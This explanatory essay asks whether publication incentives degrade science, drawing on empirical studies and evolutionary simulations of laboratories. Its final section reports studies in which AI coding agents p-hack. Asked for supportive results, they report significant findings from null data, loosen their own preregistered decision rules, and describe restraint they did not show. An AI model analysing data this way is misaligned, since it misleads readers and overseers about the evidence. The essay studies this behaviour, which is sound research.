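The most productive scientists don't appear to produce the worst science, and neither do countries that tie careers or funding to publications. This is evidence against "publish or perish" being the main cause of bad science. Highly cited authors also corrected their papers more often. The results for teams suggest that colleagues who work closely together catch one another's errors.

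Retraction rates were higher in countries that pay scientists cash bonuses for publishing, though this result depended on which author of each paper the researchers examined. The result is evidence for the career pressure hypothesis, because cash bonuses put scientists under career pressure. Fanelli and colleagues did not count it as such because they considered cash a source of corruption rather than of pressure.

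High output is also a poor sign of pressure to publish. A professor with 200 papers may need the next one much less than a postdoc with three, and in Italy self-citation rose most among the people who still had to qualify. Greater pressure could explain the results for early-career scientists, but so could inexperience. If young scientists with few papers were the most desperate, output might affect the risk of retraction differently at different career stages, but Fanelli and colleagues found no sign that it did.

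Retractions are also a poor measure of misconduct because they probably miss most of it. *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct* cites estimates that 1–4% of biomedical papers contain problematic images and that 1–2% of scientists admit to having made up or falsified data at least once. The 2015 study found only 611 usable retractions from two years of publishing across all of science. Young scientists may have more retractions partly because they are less able to defend themselves against an accusation. Because the study compares papers within the same journal, it would also miss any effect of pressure on where people publish, such as desperate scientists turning to careless journals.

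Journals also don't retract a paper merely because its authors rushed. A structure with a resolution of 3.0 ångströms may be an honest account of a mediocre crystal. Exaggerated effects are a closer measure of ordinary carelessness, but the 2017 study compared scientists only with others who had worked on the same question. If pressure led all of them to exaggerate by the same amount, the study would not detect it. The country categories are also crude, since they treat every scientist in the United States as under the same pressure.

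### The same work without the race

A better test would look at scientists who do similar work but have less to gain from being first, such as those in structural-genomics consortia. Governments began to fund these large teams in the early 2000s to solve the structures of as many different kinds of protein as possible for others to use. These scientists still had jobs to keep, but they published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for ordinary laboratories.

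If important proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for both groups. Hill and Stein therefore compared how much each group's work changed between low-potential and high-potential proteins:

| | Ordinary laboratories | Structural-genomics consortia |
|---|---|---|
| Structures | 16,215 | 4,219 |
| Time from X-rays to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower |

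Ordinary laboratories and consortia produced about equally good structures for the least important proteins. As importance rose, the laboratories worked faster and their quality fell sharply, while the consortia took longer and lost much less quality. The loss was 0.65 for the laboratories and 0.26 for the consortia, so about 60% of it disappears when scientists have less reason to race.

Hill and Stein think this is probably an underestimate. The consortia did publish some papers, so competition may also have caused part of their smaller loss. If it caused all of that loss, career pressure would account for the whole decline.

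The 60% figure could also be too high. The consortia wanted variety, so they may have been freer to drop a difficult protein and choose another. If they left the most difficult of the important proteins to ordinary laboratories, the quality of their structures would have fallen less even if they were just as eager to publish. The consortia's structures were smaller and simpler on average. Adjusting for size leaves the share at about 60%, but small proteins can be difficult too. Changing a single amino acid, one of the units that make up a protein, can prevent the protein from forming good crystals.

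The 60% estimate is still much better evidence than a count of retractions, because it comes from comparing the measured quality of similar work done under different rewards. The remaining 40% may have nothing to do with careers, since even a scientist with no rivals can't get a detailed structure from a poor crystal.

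## Simulated laboratories in which nobody cheats

Even the scientists in the structural-genomics consortia had jobs to keep, but a computer simulation can leave out such motives. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated 100 laboratories that never cheated, had no information about the reward rule and never changed their methods. The quality of research still fell sharply, because new laboratories copied the methods of those that had published the most.

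### How the model works

Each laboratory has two traits, power and effort. Its power, W, is the probability that it confirms a true hypothesis. This probability applies to the whole investigation and not only the statistical test, so a laboratory that declared every hypothesis true would have a power of 1. Its effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and stands for everything that prevents false positives without reducing power. All laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75.

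In the simplest version, each time step goes as follows:

1. Each laboratory begins a study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e), so the more careful laboratories run fewer studies.
2. It tests a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true. A true hypothesis gives a positive result with probability W, and a false one with probability α.
3. Journals publish every positive result and no negative ones. Each paper earns the laboratory one point.
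4. The program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest.
5. It picks another ten at random and copies the one with the most points. The copy has a 1% chance of a small random change in a trait, which is as likely to be an increase as a decrease.

The false-positive rate depends on both traits:

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

At the starting values this gives 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 75) = 0.05, the conventional 5%. If effort falls to 10, it gives 0.8 ÷ 3, or 27%. A laboratory survives for about 100 steps on average, and the formulas give its expected record over that time:

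| Effort | Studies | Papers | False-positive rate | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 7.8 | 5% | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 19.9 | 20% | 69% |
| 10 | 80 | 25.6 | 27% | 75% |
| 1 | 100 | 68 | 67% | 88% |

In the table, the least careful laboratory publishes nearly nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It runs only 1.6 times as many studies, so speed explains little of the difference. Most of it comes from false positives, which journals publish as readily as true ones. The least careful laboratory also makes slightly more true discoveries, eight compared with five, but a reader would have to find them among 60 false ones.

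### Effort falls although nobody reduces it

Smaldino and McElreath first held effort constant and let power change. Power and the false-positive rate both rose to 100%, so every study confirmed its hypothesis. They considered this unrealistic because institutions can check some aspects of power, such as sample size. They then fixed power at 0.8 and let effort change. Effort fell, and false discoveries came to dominate the literature.

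The advantage that drives this is tiny at first. By the formulas, a laboratory with an effort of 74 publishes about 0.6% more than one with 75, or one extra paper in 20 lifetimes. No supervisor or hiring committee could notice such a difference. But the program copies the most successful of ten laboratories at every step, so those with slightly lower effort are copied slightly more often than chance would predict. The advantage also grows as effort falls, and going from 10 to 9 raises output by nearly 7%.

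Each simulation ran for a million steps, enough to replace all 100 laboratories about 10,000 times. No real science has had that many generations, but real laboratories differ from one another much more than the simulated ones do, which would speed up the decline. The model can therefore show which way selection pushes methods, but not how quickly.

As evidence that something similar has happened, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and it had not improved in five decades, although methodologists had been calling for larger samples since 1962. Selection would explain why the advice made no difference, because researchers who followed it would publish less and train fewer successors. But the figures are also consistent with researchers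 knowingly ignoring the advice to advance their careers.

### Why penalties for failed replications did not help

Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories replicate published findings. Every replication was published and earned half a point. The laboratory that made the original finding gained a tenth of a point if the replication succeeded and lost 100 points if it failed, far more than most laboratories earn in a lifetime. Effort still collapsed. It fell more slowly when replications made up a fixed 25% or even 50% of all studies, but it still ended near its minimum.

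To find out why, they set up a simpler contest with no copying, between 50 laboratories with an effort of 75 and 50 with an effort of 15. When replication was common enough, the careful laboratories did better on average, but the highest scores still went to careless laboratories that had never had a result fail to replicate. By a rough calculation, if 1% of studies are replications, about half of the careless laboratories never have such a failure in their lifetime. The full model copies the highest-scoring laboratory in a random group of ten, and such a group would nearly always include a careless laboratory with many papers and no failed replications.

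The penalty in the full model is also weaker than it looks, because laboratories choose what to replicate at random from the latest million published results. A hundred laboratories can publish at most 100 results in a step, so a million results go back at least 10,000 steps, or about 100 laboratory lifetimes. Once the literature has grown that large, around 99% of the findings open to replication come from laboratories that have already closed and have no points to lose.

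Smaldino and McElreath described their assumptions as extremely favourable to replication. The size of the penalty was favourable, but the penalty was poorly targeted. Their result shows that occasional checks on a vast old literature don't protect research methods, but not whether checks on recent work would. Psychologists mostly replicate recent work, as Smaldino and McElreath point out. Barnett, Zardo and Graves concluded from a 2018 simulation that randomly auditing laboratories could be an affordable way to improve research.

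### The model's own replication

In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023), Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues rebuilt the model from its published description. Kohrt wrote the new program in a different language without looking at the original code, and the two original authors joined only later, to discuss the results. Four of the five simulation figures showed the same pattern as the originals. For the two basic simulations, in which power or effort evolved alone, the final values matched to within 1%.

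The exception was the simulation in which laboratories could inherit a tendency to replicate. Smaldino and McElreath had reported that the share of replications rose slowly from 1% to about 8%. In the new version it rose to nearly 100% after about 730,000 steps and then fell again. Because of a coding error, the original program always used the starting rate of 1% instead of the rate each laboratory had inherited, so the inherited rate had no effect on success. The inherited rate had drifted upwards only because it could not fall below zero.

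The corrected result follows from how points are awarded. At the start, a new study has a 12.5% chance of earning one point, while a replication is certain to earn half a point, so replicating earns four times as many points on average. But replications are published whatever the result, so a laboratory gains nothing by doing them carefully. Careless replicators work faster and take over. Once effort has fallen below about 3.6, more than half of new studies give positive results. New research then earns more points than replication, and the laboratories return to it with worse methods than they had at the start.

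Effort therefore fell partly because replication spread. A funder who paid laboratories for each replication would have given them another count to maximise.

Kohrt and colleagues ran the corrected simulation for longer, up to four million steps, and the false-positive rate settled at 67%, much as in the original. They also found that the original program copied a laboratory before closing one, while the article described the opposite order, though they thought this mattered little. The article had also misprinted the effort values 75 and 15 as 0.75 and 0.15.

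These checks show that the main result does not come from a programming mistake, but they provide less evidence about whether it holds for other parameter values. The replication kept Smaldino and McElreath's settings, and they had not published a full sensitivity analysis. They believed their conclusion would hold as long as negative results are harder to publish or carelessness increases output. The formulas support this. If journals published every result, a laboratory with minimum effort would lose its advantage from false positives but would still publish 60% more than one with an effort of 75.

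### Researchers who do plan their careers

*Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions* (Higginson and Munafò, 2016) instead models a researcher who wants only to maximise the career value of their publications. The researcher has enough resources to collect 2,000 observations, and starting any study uses the equivalent of 20 observations. They decide how to divide these resources between looking for new effects and confirming known ones, and how large to make each exploratory study. Journals publish exploratory studies only if the results are statistically significant.

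If N is the number of exploratory papers and M the number of confirmatory ones, the career value is:

γN + 1 − e^(−φ(N + M))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not effort. The first term is a bonus for novelty. The rest rewards all papers, but each adds less than the one before, and when φ is large, only the first few count for much.

As in the earlier comparison of 80% and 30% power, small studies pay because they yield more significant results from the same resources. Suppose that one effect in five is real, with a correlation of 0.21, and that the researcher spends everything on comparing pairs of groups. Ignoring any preference among editors for larger samples, the standard formulas give:

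| Power | People per group | Studies | Papers | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85 | 11 | 2.1 | 20% |
| 30% | 22 | 31 | 3.1 | 40% |
| 15% | 9 | 53 | 3.7 | 57% |

Higginson and Munafò did include such a preference, and still found that a researcher's best strategy was to spend most of their effort seeking novel results in studies with 10–40% power. About half of the resulting papers reached the wrong conclusion. If false positives did nothing for a researcher's career, the best sample size would be four times as large.

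Higginson and Munafò suggest that assessors consider more of each researcher's work and give less weight to novelty. Assessors often ask to see only a researcher's few best papers, partly to discourage mass production; Britain's national assessment asked for four. In the model, however, this makes one striking result worth more than a series of careful confirmations. They calculate that their change would lead to much more confirmatory work but only slightly increase the power of exploratory studies. To increase that power further, they suggest that journals demand larger samples and stricter significance thresholds.

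They noted that a literature in which about half the findings are correct resembles the results of the large replication projects. This is weak support for the model, because its figure depends on assumptions about how many effects are real and how large they are. Smaldino and McElreath's model also produces bad methods, even though none of its simulated researchers plan their careers. We therefore can't tell from small studies in a real field whether its researchers chose them for advantage or inherited the practice.

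### What halted the decline

*Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) extended the model to test reforms that leave hiring by output in place. A laboratory's only trait is now its false-positive rate, which starts at 5%. A new laboratory has ten units of money, spends one on each study, and needs grants once the money runs out. At each step, ten laboratories apply for one grant, and the funder's rule determines which of them gets it.

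When funders chose the applicant with the most papers, false-positive rates rose unchecked, as before. Choosing by lottery slowed the rise but did not prevent it. A lottery ignores quality as well as output, so it does not counter the selection that still takes place in hiring. Giving the money to the most rigorous applicant kept false positives low, especially when grants were small. With large grants, a careless laboratory that was lucky early could publish for a long time before it had to apply again.

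Even an imperfect funder could help, either by reserving as little as a fifth of the grants for the most rigorous laboratories or by using a modified lottery, which excludes laboratories above a certain false-positive rate and draws at random from the rest. In many of the simulations, excluding only laboratories with rates above 30% cut the share of false findings by 60% compared with an ordinary lottery. A laboratory over the limit runs out of money and can no longer publish enough for others to copy it.

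Publishing negative results did much less on its own. If journals publish 90% of negative results, a laboratory with a false-positive rate of 5% gets 91% of its studies into print, while one that calls every false hypothesis true gets nearly 100%. That advantage of about 9% is enough for selection to favor the less rigorous laboratory. Rigorous laboratories could compete only when negative results were as easy to publish as positive ones, or very nearly.

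Better peer review had a similar limit and could also hide the problem. If reviewers catch 99% of false results and journals publish only positive ones, the laboratory that calls every false hypothesis true still publishes about 11% more than the careful one, but only a tenth of its published findings are false. Smaldino and colleagues found across many settings that the published record improved much more than the methods behind it. The literature would look healthier to a reader, but that improvement would depend entirely on the reviewers.

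These results are probably too hopeful. To keep the model manageable, Smaldino and colleagues dropped the rule that careful work takes longer, and they acknowledged that restoring it would probably weaken the reforms. Under the original formulas, publishing negative results as readily as positive ones would then no longer be enough, because careless laboratories would still be faster. The funder in the model also knows each laboratory's exact false-positive rate. A real funder has to rely on signs such as preregistration or open data, which researchers could adopt without taking more care.

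### Two outcomes instead of one

Mathematical versions of the model suggest that the decline is not inevitable. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, let effort improve the choice of hypotheses as well as the tests. A laboratory with minimum effort picks hypotheses that have a 1% chance of being true. As effort increases the chance approaches 25%:

chance that a hypothesis is true = (0.01 + 0.25(e − 1)) / e

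This comes to 13% at an effort of 2 and about 23% at 10. Cutting corners can now reduce output, because a laboratory that tests strictly but puts a little less thought into what to test will confirm fewer hypotheses and publish less. In the simulations, effort rose and false positives became rare without any replication. Giving every laboratory hypotheses with a 25% chance of being true did not work, because effort then brought no advantage.

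But laboratories that started with very little effort still declined, and Stewart and Plotkin expect this to be a danger in every field. Replication helped only when combined with good theory.

Their good outcome also depends on treating effort as a single trait that governs both how laboratories choose hypotheses and how strictly they test them. A real psychologist could read widely, choose a plausible hypothesis and then p-hack the experiment. If the simulated laboratories could inherit the two habits separately, those with careful theory and careless testing would probably publish more than those that were careful in both.

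In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found two stable outcomes when both authors and reviewers adapt. Authors write either to get accepted or to explore, and reviewers either check a paper carefully or judge it by its appearance. Suppose writing for acceptance gives an author one point less than exploring when all reviews are careful, and three points more when all are superficial. Writing for acceptance is then the better choice once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. Papers written for acceptance also take little effort to produce, so reviewers get more of them and have more reason to skim.

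Authors and reviewers can therefore both settle into bad habits that neither group would benefit from abandoning alone. A small reform would fail, but a large temporary one might have a lasting effect if it changed enough people's behavior at once. The numbers in the study are illustrations, not estimates for any real journal or conference. But the study does show that peer review can't be treated as a fixed safeguard, because the reward rule affects reviewers too.

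### How well the assumptions hold

All the evolutionary models depend on methods passing from one laboratory to the next. Students do learn habits from their supervisors, and researchers copy people they admire, but Smaldino and McElreath argued for this without measuring how closely methods are inherited. The geneticists who tightened their standards as a field are a clear exception, and so are particle physicists, who require much stronger evidence than p = 0.05 before they announce a discovery. In such fields, a careless supervisor's students would still have to meet the common standard.

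The models also assume that output decides who succeeds. The 2016 version is extreme, because it copies the most productive of ten laboratories. Smaldino and colleagues tried a gentler rule, in which any laboratory could be copied with a probability proportional to its number of papers. The results were only slightly less dramatic, but this rule still rewarded only the number of papers. Smaldino and McElreath accept that real committees also consider the importance and quality of a scientist's work, and that in some fields this may be enough to prevent the decline.

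If selection for output has been strong, scientists who stay in research should be producing more. Smaldino and McElreath cited evolutionary biologists hired by France's national research centre, who averaged 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. In *More Papers, Not More Output*, Leibel (2026) tested this on a much larger scale, using researchers in Western countries who began publishing in 1996 or later. Those who started in the early 2010s had 22–46% more papers after ten years than those who started in the late 1990s, depending on the field. Their papers also had 39–62% more authors. When credit was divided among authors by their likely contribution, output changed by −9% to +8%, and no field showed an increase that held up under other reasonable methods.

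This agrees with the earlier study of 40,000 researchers. Real scientists can lengthen their publication lists by co-authoring papers, without any loss of rigour, but the simulated laboratories cannot because they never collaborate.

Leibel's data don't rule out a decline in methods. They cover engineering, chemistry, and the earth, life and health sciences, but not psychology or the social sciences, where Smaldino and McElreath found their evidence of low statistical power. They also count papers without measuring the care that went into them. If a typical paper now takes more work than it did in the 1990s, constant output could mean that researchers are putting in more effort, or that they are spreading the same effort over more work.

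The most damaging assumption is that nobody judges quality independently. In the original model, a false positive earns as much as a discovery unless someone happens to replicate it. The modified lottery shows how much changes when a funder can recognise even just the worst laboratories and acts on that knowledge.

### Survival without motive

The 2016 model includes survival by output but leaves out motive. There are only 100 places, and a laboratory's methods last only if it publishes more than others. No laboratory wants a job, fears losing one or adjusts its work to the reward rule, so there is no career pressure in the sense used here. Effort still fell from around 75, so the decline did not require career pressure.

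The count still has to determine which methods continue, because if the program chose the laboratory to copy at random, the small changes would raise effort as often as they lowered it, and nothing would push research towards carelessness.

Selection works only as fast as laboratories replace one another, which helps to distinguish its effects from those of career pressure. Italian professors cited themselves more within a year of the new thresholds, too soon for a new generation to have taken over, so they must have changed their own behaviour. Low statistical power persisted through five decades of advice and several generations of psychologists, long enough for selection to have played a part.

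## AI agents analysing data with no career at stake

Unlike the simulated laboratories, which followed formulas and had no data to analyse, AI research agents write code, run it, read the results and decide what to try next. They have no job or reputation to protect. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 social scientists, found that 20% had already adopted coding agents in their work. Several research teams have tested whether such agents p-hack, often on questions that many human teams had already studied.

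### When human teams share a dataset

In 2018 Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, according to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026). *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so some teams' best estimate was a slight bias against players with lighter skin.

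In a larger 2022 study, Breznau and colleagues asked 73 teams to use an international survey to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates of the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers recorded the teams' decisions in great detail, but about 95% of the variation in the results remained unexplained.

The organisers of both studies reported every team's answer, so a team had little to gain from finding an effect, but its members could still have had opinions. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the immigration study and found that the teams' results followed their views. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, measured the difference between opposing sides among 42 of the teams. For each rise of one percentage point in immigrants' share of the population, anti-immigration teams'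 estimates of the change in support for welfare were on average 2.8 points lower than those of pro-immigration teams.

Miao and colleagues counted a team as anti-immigration if it had strongly expected the hypothesis that immigration weakens the welfare state to be true. Someone can expect this without opposing immigration, so the "ideological gap" may not be about politics. Bertran and colleagues report that the original analyses of the soccer and immigration studies found no strong link between teams' expectations and their results, so the estimated size of the human bias depends partly on who analyses the teams' results.

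In finance, Menkveld and colleagues (2024) gave 164 teams the same trading records from a European futures market and six hypotheses to test. The middle half of the teams' estimates covered a range about as wide as the standard error of a single estimate. A reader who saw only one team's paper would therefore have considerably underestimated the uncertainty.

### 150 agents and one stock-market fund

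Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, copied the finance study's design with 150 agents running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But they used different data (ten years of trades in a fund that tracks the American S&P 500 index), and only one of their six hypotheses was the same, so the two studies don't show whether people or agents disagree more.

The instructions defined the gap between buying and selling prices exactly, and all 150 agents found that it had narrowed. They disagreed about whether trading volume had risen or fallen. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and typically found growth of about 6% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a decline of nearly 5%. Both answers can be right, because the fund's share price had risen a great deal.

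Gao and Xiao argue that AI agents have none of the incentives or individual training that divide human researchers, so disagreement among the agents shows how vague the question is. This fits the result for volume, but it fits less well with their finding that two Anthropic models tended to choose different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87 of the 100 agents using the Sonnet model chose one standard statistic, and all 50 using the Opus model chose another. Both models were given the same question, so part of the disagreement came from differences between the models.

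The agents then revised their work twice. Written comments from AI reviewers led 42% of them to change how they described a measure, but the estimates remained as far apart as before. Each agent then saw the five highest-rated papers, and many copied them. The proportion using one measure of price impact rose from 56% to 99%. The top papers disagreed on how to measure trading volume, and 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports a similar pilot, in which agents also seemed to converge by imitation rather than by weighing the alternatives. Methods spread similarly in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, where laboratories copied whoever scored best.

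### Asking an agent for a result

P-hacking requires a preference for some results over others, so disagreement alone does not amount to it. Asher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, looked for such a preference in 640 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They used four published studies that had found no effect. The estimates changed little under neutral instructions or instructions that suggested a direction, but some explicit requests got the agents to produce inflated estimates.

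Bertran and colleagues found a similar pattern in 4,946 analyses by four language models, using the soccer data and two other datasets. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible, told others that it was plausible, and described it neutrally to a third group. They asked two more groups to look for support for it, one more strongly than the other. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference to how often agents supported it. But agents given the stronger request supported it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than those told it was implausible, depending on the dataset.

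A separate AI auditor read the full record of each analysis, including the code and everything the agent had tried. It rejected 21–23% of the analyses under the first three descriptions, compared with 53% and 57% under the two requests for support. Removing the rejected analyses narrowed the gap but did not close it, even though the auditor had more information than most journal reviewers, who rarely see the analyses that an author tried and left out.

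### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao and colleagues gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief about the question, based on a real position in the literature. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask for any particular result. The four questions were how immigration affects public support for welfare, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. Each question had two opposing beliefs, and 20 agents worked with each belief, for 160 in all.

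An agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, and it could see all its earlier results before designing the next ten. At the end it chose one of the 100 models as its finding.

On all four questions, the agents' findings leaned towards the beliefs they had been given. For immigration, the gap between the two sides was 0.020, or 72% of the gap of 0.028 among human teams. Because Miao and colleagues assigned each agent its belief, they could show that the belief caused the gap. The human teams came with their own beliefs, so their gap might partly reflect other differences, such as training.

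The agents resembled people less closely in how certain their findings looked. The gap between the two sides' z-statistics was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams. One possible reason is that some of the agents' models treated every respondent as independent evidence. The survey covered about 152,000 people but only about 107 combinations of country and year, and immigration varies only between those combinations, so a model of that kind will greatly overstate the certainty of its results. Miao and colleagues used another AI system to find and fix faulty standard errors, but it may have missed some.

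They also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real connection with attitudes to welfare. The two sides still differed by 0.008, which shows that the choice of analysis can create a disagreement even when there is no real connection to find. The gap was two and a half times as large on the real data, so most of it probably depended on patterns the agents found there, whether or not immigration had caused them.

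Reviewers found no serious error in most of the findings. A Codex reviewer passed 137 of the 160 (86%), with no significant difference between the two sides, and Miao and colleagues based their main results on those 137. They also had people with doctoral-level training in statistics judge 40 of the findings, with three people judging each. At least two of the three passed 31 of the 40 (78%). These reviewers did not agree closely, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They judged only whether an analysis had an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. They read a summary of the chosen model, much like the description in a published article, and did not know about the other 99 models.

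### Exploration and selection

The agents' records show when the two sides drifted apart. Miao and colleagues call the growth in the gap between the first and tenth rounds exploration, and any further growth when the agents chose their findings selection:

final gap − gap in round 1 = (gap in round 10 − gap in round 1) + (final gap − gap in round 10)

If the gap is 0.001 in the first round, 0.012 in the tenth and 0.020 in the findings, exploration accounts for 0.011 of it and selection for 0.008. In the experiment, the two sides began with almost identical results on every question, and exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the final gap.

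Models that measured immigration by the number of immigrants already living in a country usually produced negative estimates, while models that used the number arriving were more likely to produce positive ones. The odds that a pro-immigration agent would use arrivals were 2.2 times those for an anti-immigration agent.

The agents also interpreted results differently. A pro-immigration agent and an anti-immigration agent each ran a simple regression and got similar, mostly negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took these as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting them, and planned to adjust for those differences. This was a reasonable suspicion and a standard adjustment. Across all the agents' models, the adjustment made a positive result slightly less likely, so the agent had not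 simply picked a step that would help its side. It had looked for a flaw in a result that contradicted its belief, which the other agent had no reason to do.

"Exploration" may be less innocent than it sounds. An agent that sees ten results before designing ten more models can abandon an unpromising direction, just as a p-hacking psychologist can, so by the tenth round it has already done some of its selecting. The split therefore shows when the bias appeared, but not whether it came from curiosity or cherry-picking.

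### How unusual is the reported analysis?

A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often chance would produce data this extreme. Miao and colleagues propose an m-value, which keeps the data fixed and asks how often another acceptable analysis would give a result this extreme:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result as low or lower) and (share with a result as high or higher)

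To estimate it for the immigration question, they collected every model tried by their pro- and anti-immigration agents and by 20 agents with no stated belief. An AI review reduced more than 6,000 models to 4,392. The whole collection cost about $100. If 66 of the 4,392 models have a z-statistic as low as the reported one, the share is 1.5% and the m-value is 0.03. One human analysis, with a z-statistic of −12.2, had an m-value of 0.03.

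The middle 95% of the models had z-statistics from −5.3 to 2.9, ranging from strongly significant negative results to significant positive ones. The corresponding range of effect sizes was about 2.8 times as wide as an average model's own 95% confidence interval, so for this question the choice of model mattered more than chance variation in who answered the survey.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 results from the 42 human teams. If the results had been random draws from the agents' models, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among the human teams' statistically significant results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams.

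That seems too strong, because the 42 teams each reported about 21 results, so they had not searched through many models and published only the best. About a fifth of the human results also came from types of model that the agents never used. The human results may have landed at the edges of the agents' range because people worked differently from the agents.

The m-value also does not measure whether a result is correct. An unusual analysis, which gets a low m-value, can be the best one, and most of the analyses could share a flaw. The value depends on whose analyses are in the collection. Two-thirds of the agents had a belief to defend, which probably widened the range of results. If all the agents had been neutral, more of the human results might have looked extreme. Changing the software mattered less. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the collection using Codex, 93% of the human results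 stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold.

The m-value is still useful to a reader who has only the published analysis, because a small one is a reason to ask the author why that model was the right choice.

### The same estimates, a different verdict

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested Claude Code and Codex on the same immigration question and found that a belief had much less influence. They ran each agent 20 times with neutral instructions, 20 times with a stated belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, and 20 times with a request for results that supported the hypothesis. The table shows how many runs concluded that the hypothesis was right:

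| Instructions | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Request for support | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The belief changed the agents' methods, but neither agent's estimates shifted clearly towards it. Claude Code included Italy in 95% of its models, up from 58%, and Codex adjusted for fixed differences between countries and years in 65% of its models, up from 36%. The request for support raised the share of Claude Code's verdicts in favour from 10% to 90%, although its estimates were much the same. The average share of significant negative estimates in a run rose only from 19% to 26%.

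An earlier draft, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, attributes this mainly to missing decision rules. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans set a rule in advance for what would count as support, for example that at least four of six outcomes had to be significantly negative. Under the request, only eight did, and at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule declared support.

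The draft's figures suggest that missing rules were only part of the problem. Of the 20 runs, 18 declared support and 12 had no rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule declared support. Under neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. Claude Code must therefore have written easier rules or ignored the ones it had, and the draft reports some of each. Three runs loosened their criteria, and only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with ten under neutral instructions. Preregistration has the same weakness in psychology, where many researchers departed from their plans without saying so.

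Alizadeh and colleagues' findings on stated beliefs may conflict less with those of Miao and colleagues than they seem to. Miao and colleagues compared agents given opposite beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with none. Even so, the two groups barely differed in the first round. They had ten rounds to respond to results and then had to pick one model out of 100, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues' agents reported all their estimates, typically a few dozen or fewer, and did not have to choose one. Also, 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and a rise from two supporting verdicts to five could be chance or a real effect.

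### Significant results from nothing

The right answer is not known for any of these real datasets, but it is known for data simulated with no effect, where every significant result is a false positive.

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) tested eleven language models on randomized experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Each model had ten attempts at choosing how to adjust the analysis, saw the estimate and p-value each time, and then had to say whether the effect was significant. The models were not asked to find a significant effect. Their false-positive rates ranged from 9.6% to 12.5%, instead of 5%. The ten overlapping attempts raised the rate about as much as one extra independent test, which would bring it to just under 10%.

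The rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9% when a model had to commit to each analysis before it saw the next batch of data. When the experimenters reran the analyses from those runs on the complete data and reported the most significant one, the rate rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1%. The analyses were the same both times, so the lower rate must have come from choosing them before seeing the data.

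Asking for a good result had a much larger effect. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. The psychologists' 2011 simulation, which combined four ways of p-hacking, had produced a rate of 61%. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

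Gunsilius and colleagues developed a correction that would be impossible with a human researcher. They reset the agent and run it again on many subsamples of the data, then compare how often it picks the same analysis when the p-value is at least as small as the original one with how often it picks it overall:

λ = (rate of choosing the analysis when its result looks favourable) ÷ (overall rate of choosing it)

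corrected p-value = λ × original p-value

If an agent chooses an analysis in 40% of the favourable subsamples but only 20% of all subsamples, λ is 2, and a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. If the agent would have chosen the analysis anyway, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. In simulations, multiplying the p-value by λ brought the false-positive rate down to nearly 5%.

On the immigration data, an agent using GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. An agent's description of its own restraint is therefore poor evidence of what it did. But in a test on data from a well-known minimum-wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time, even though the instructions asked for the most statistically compelling result.

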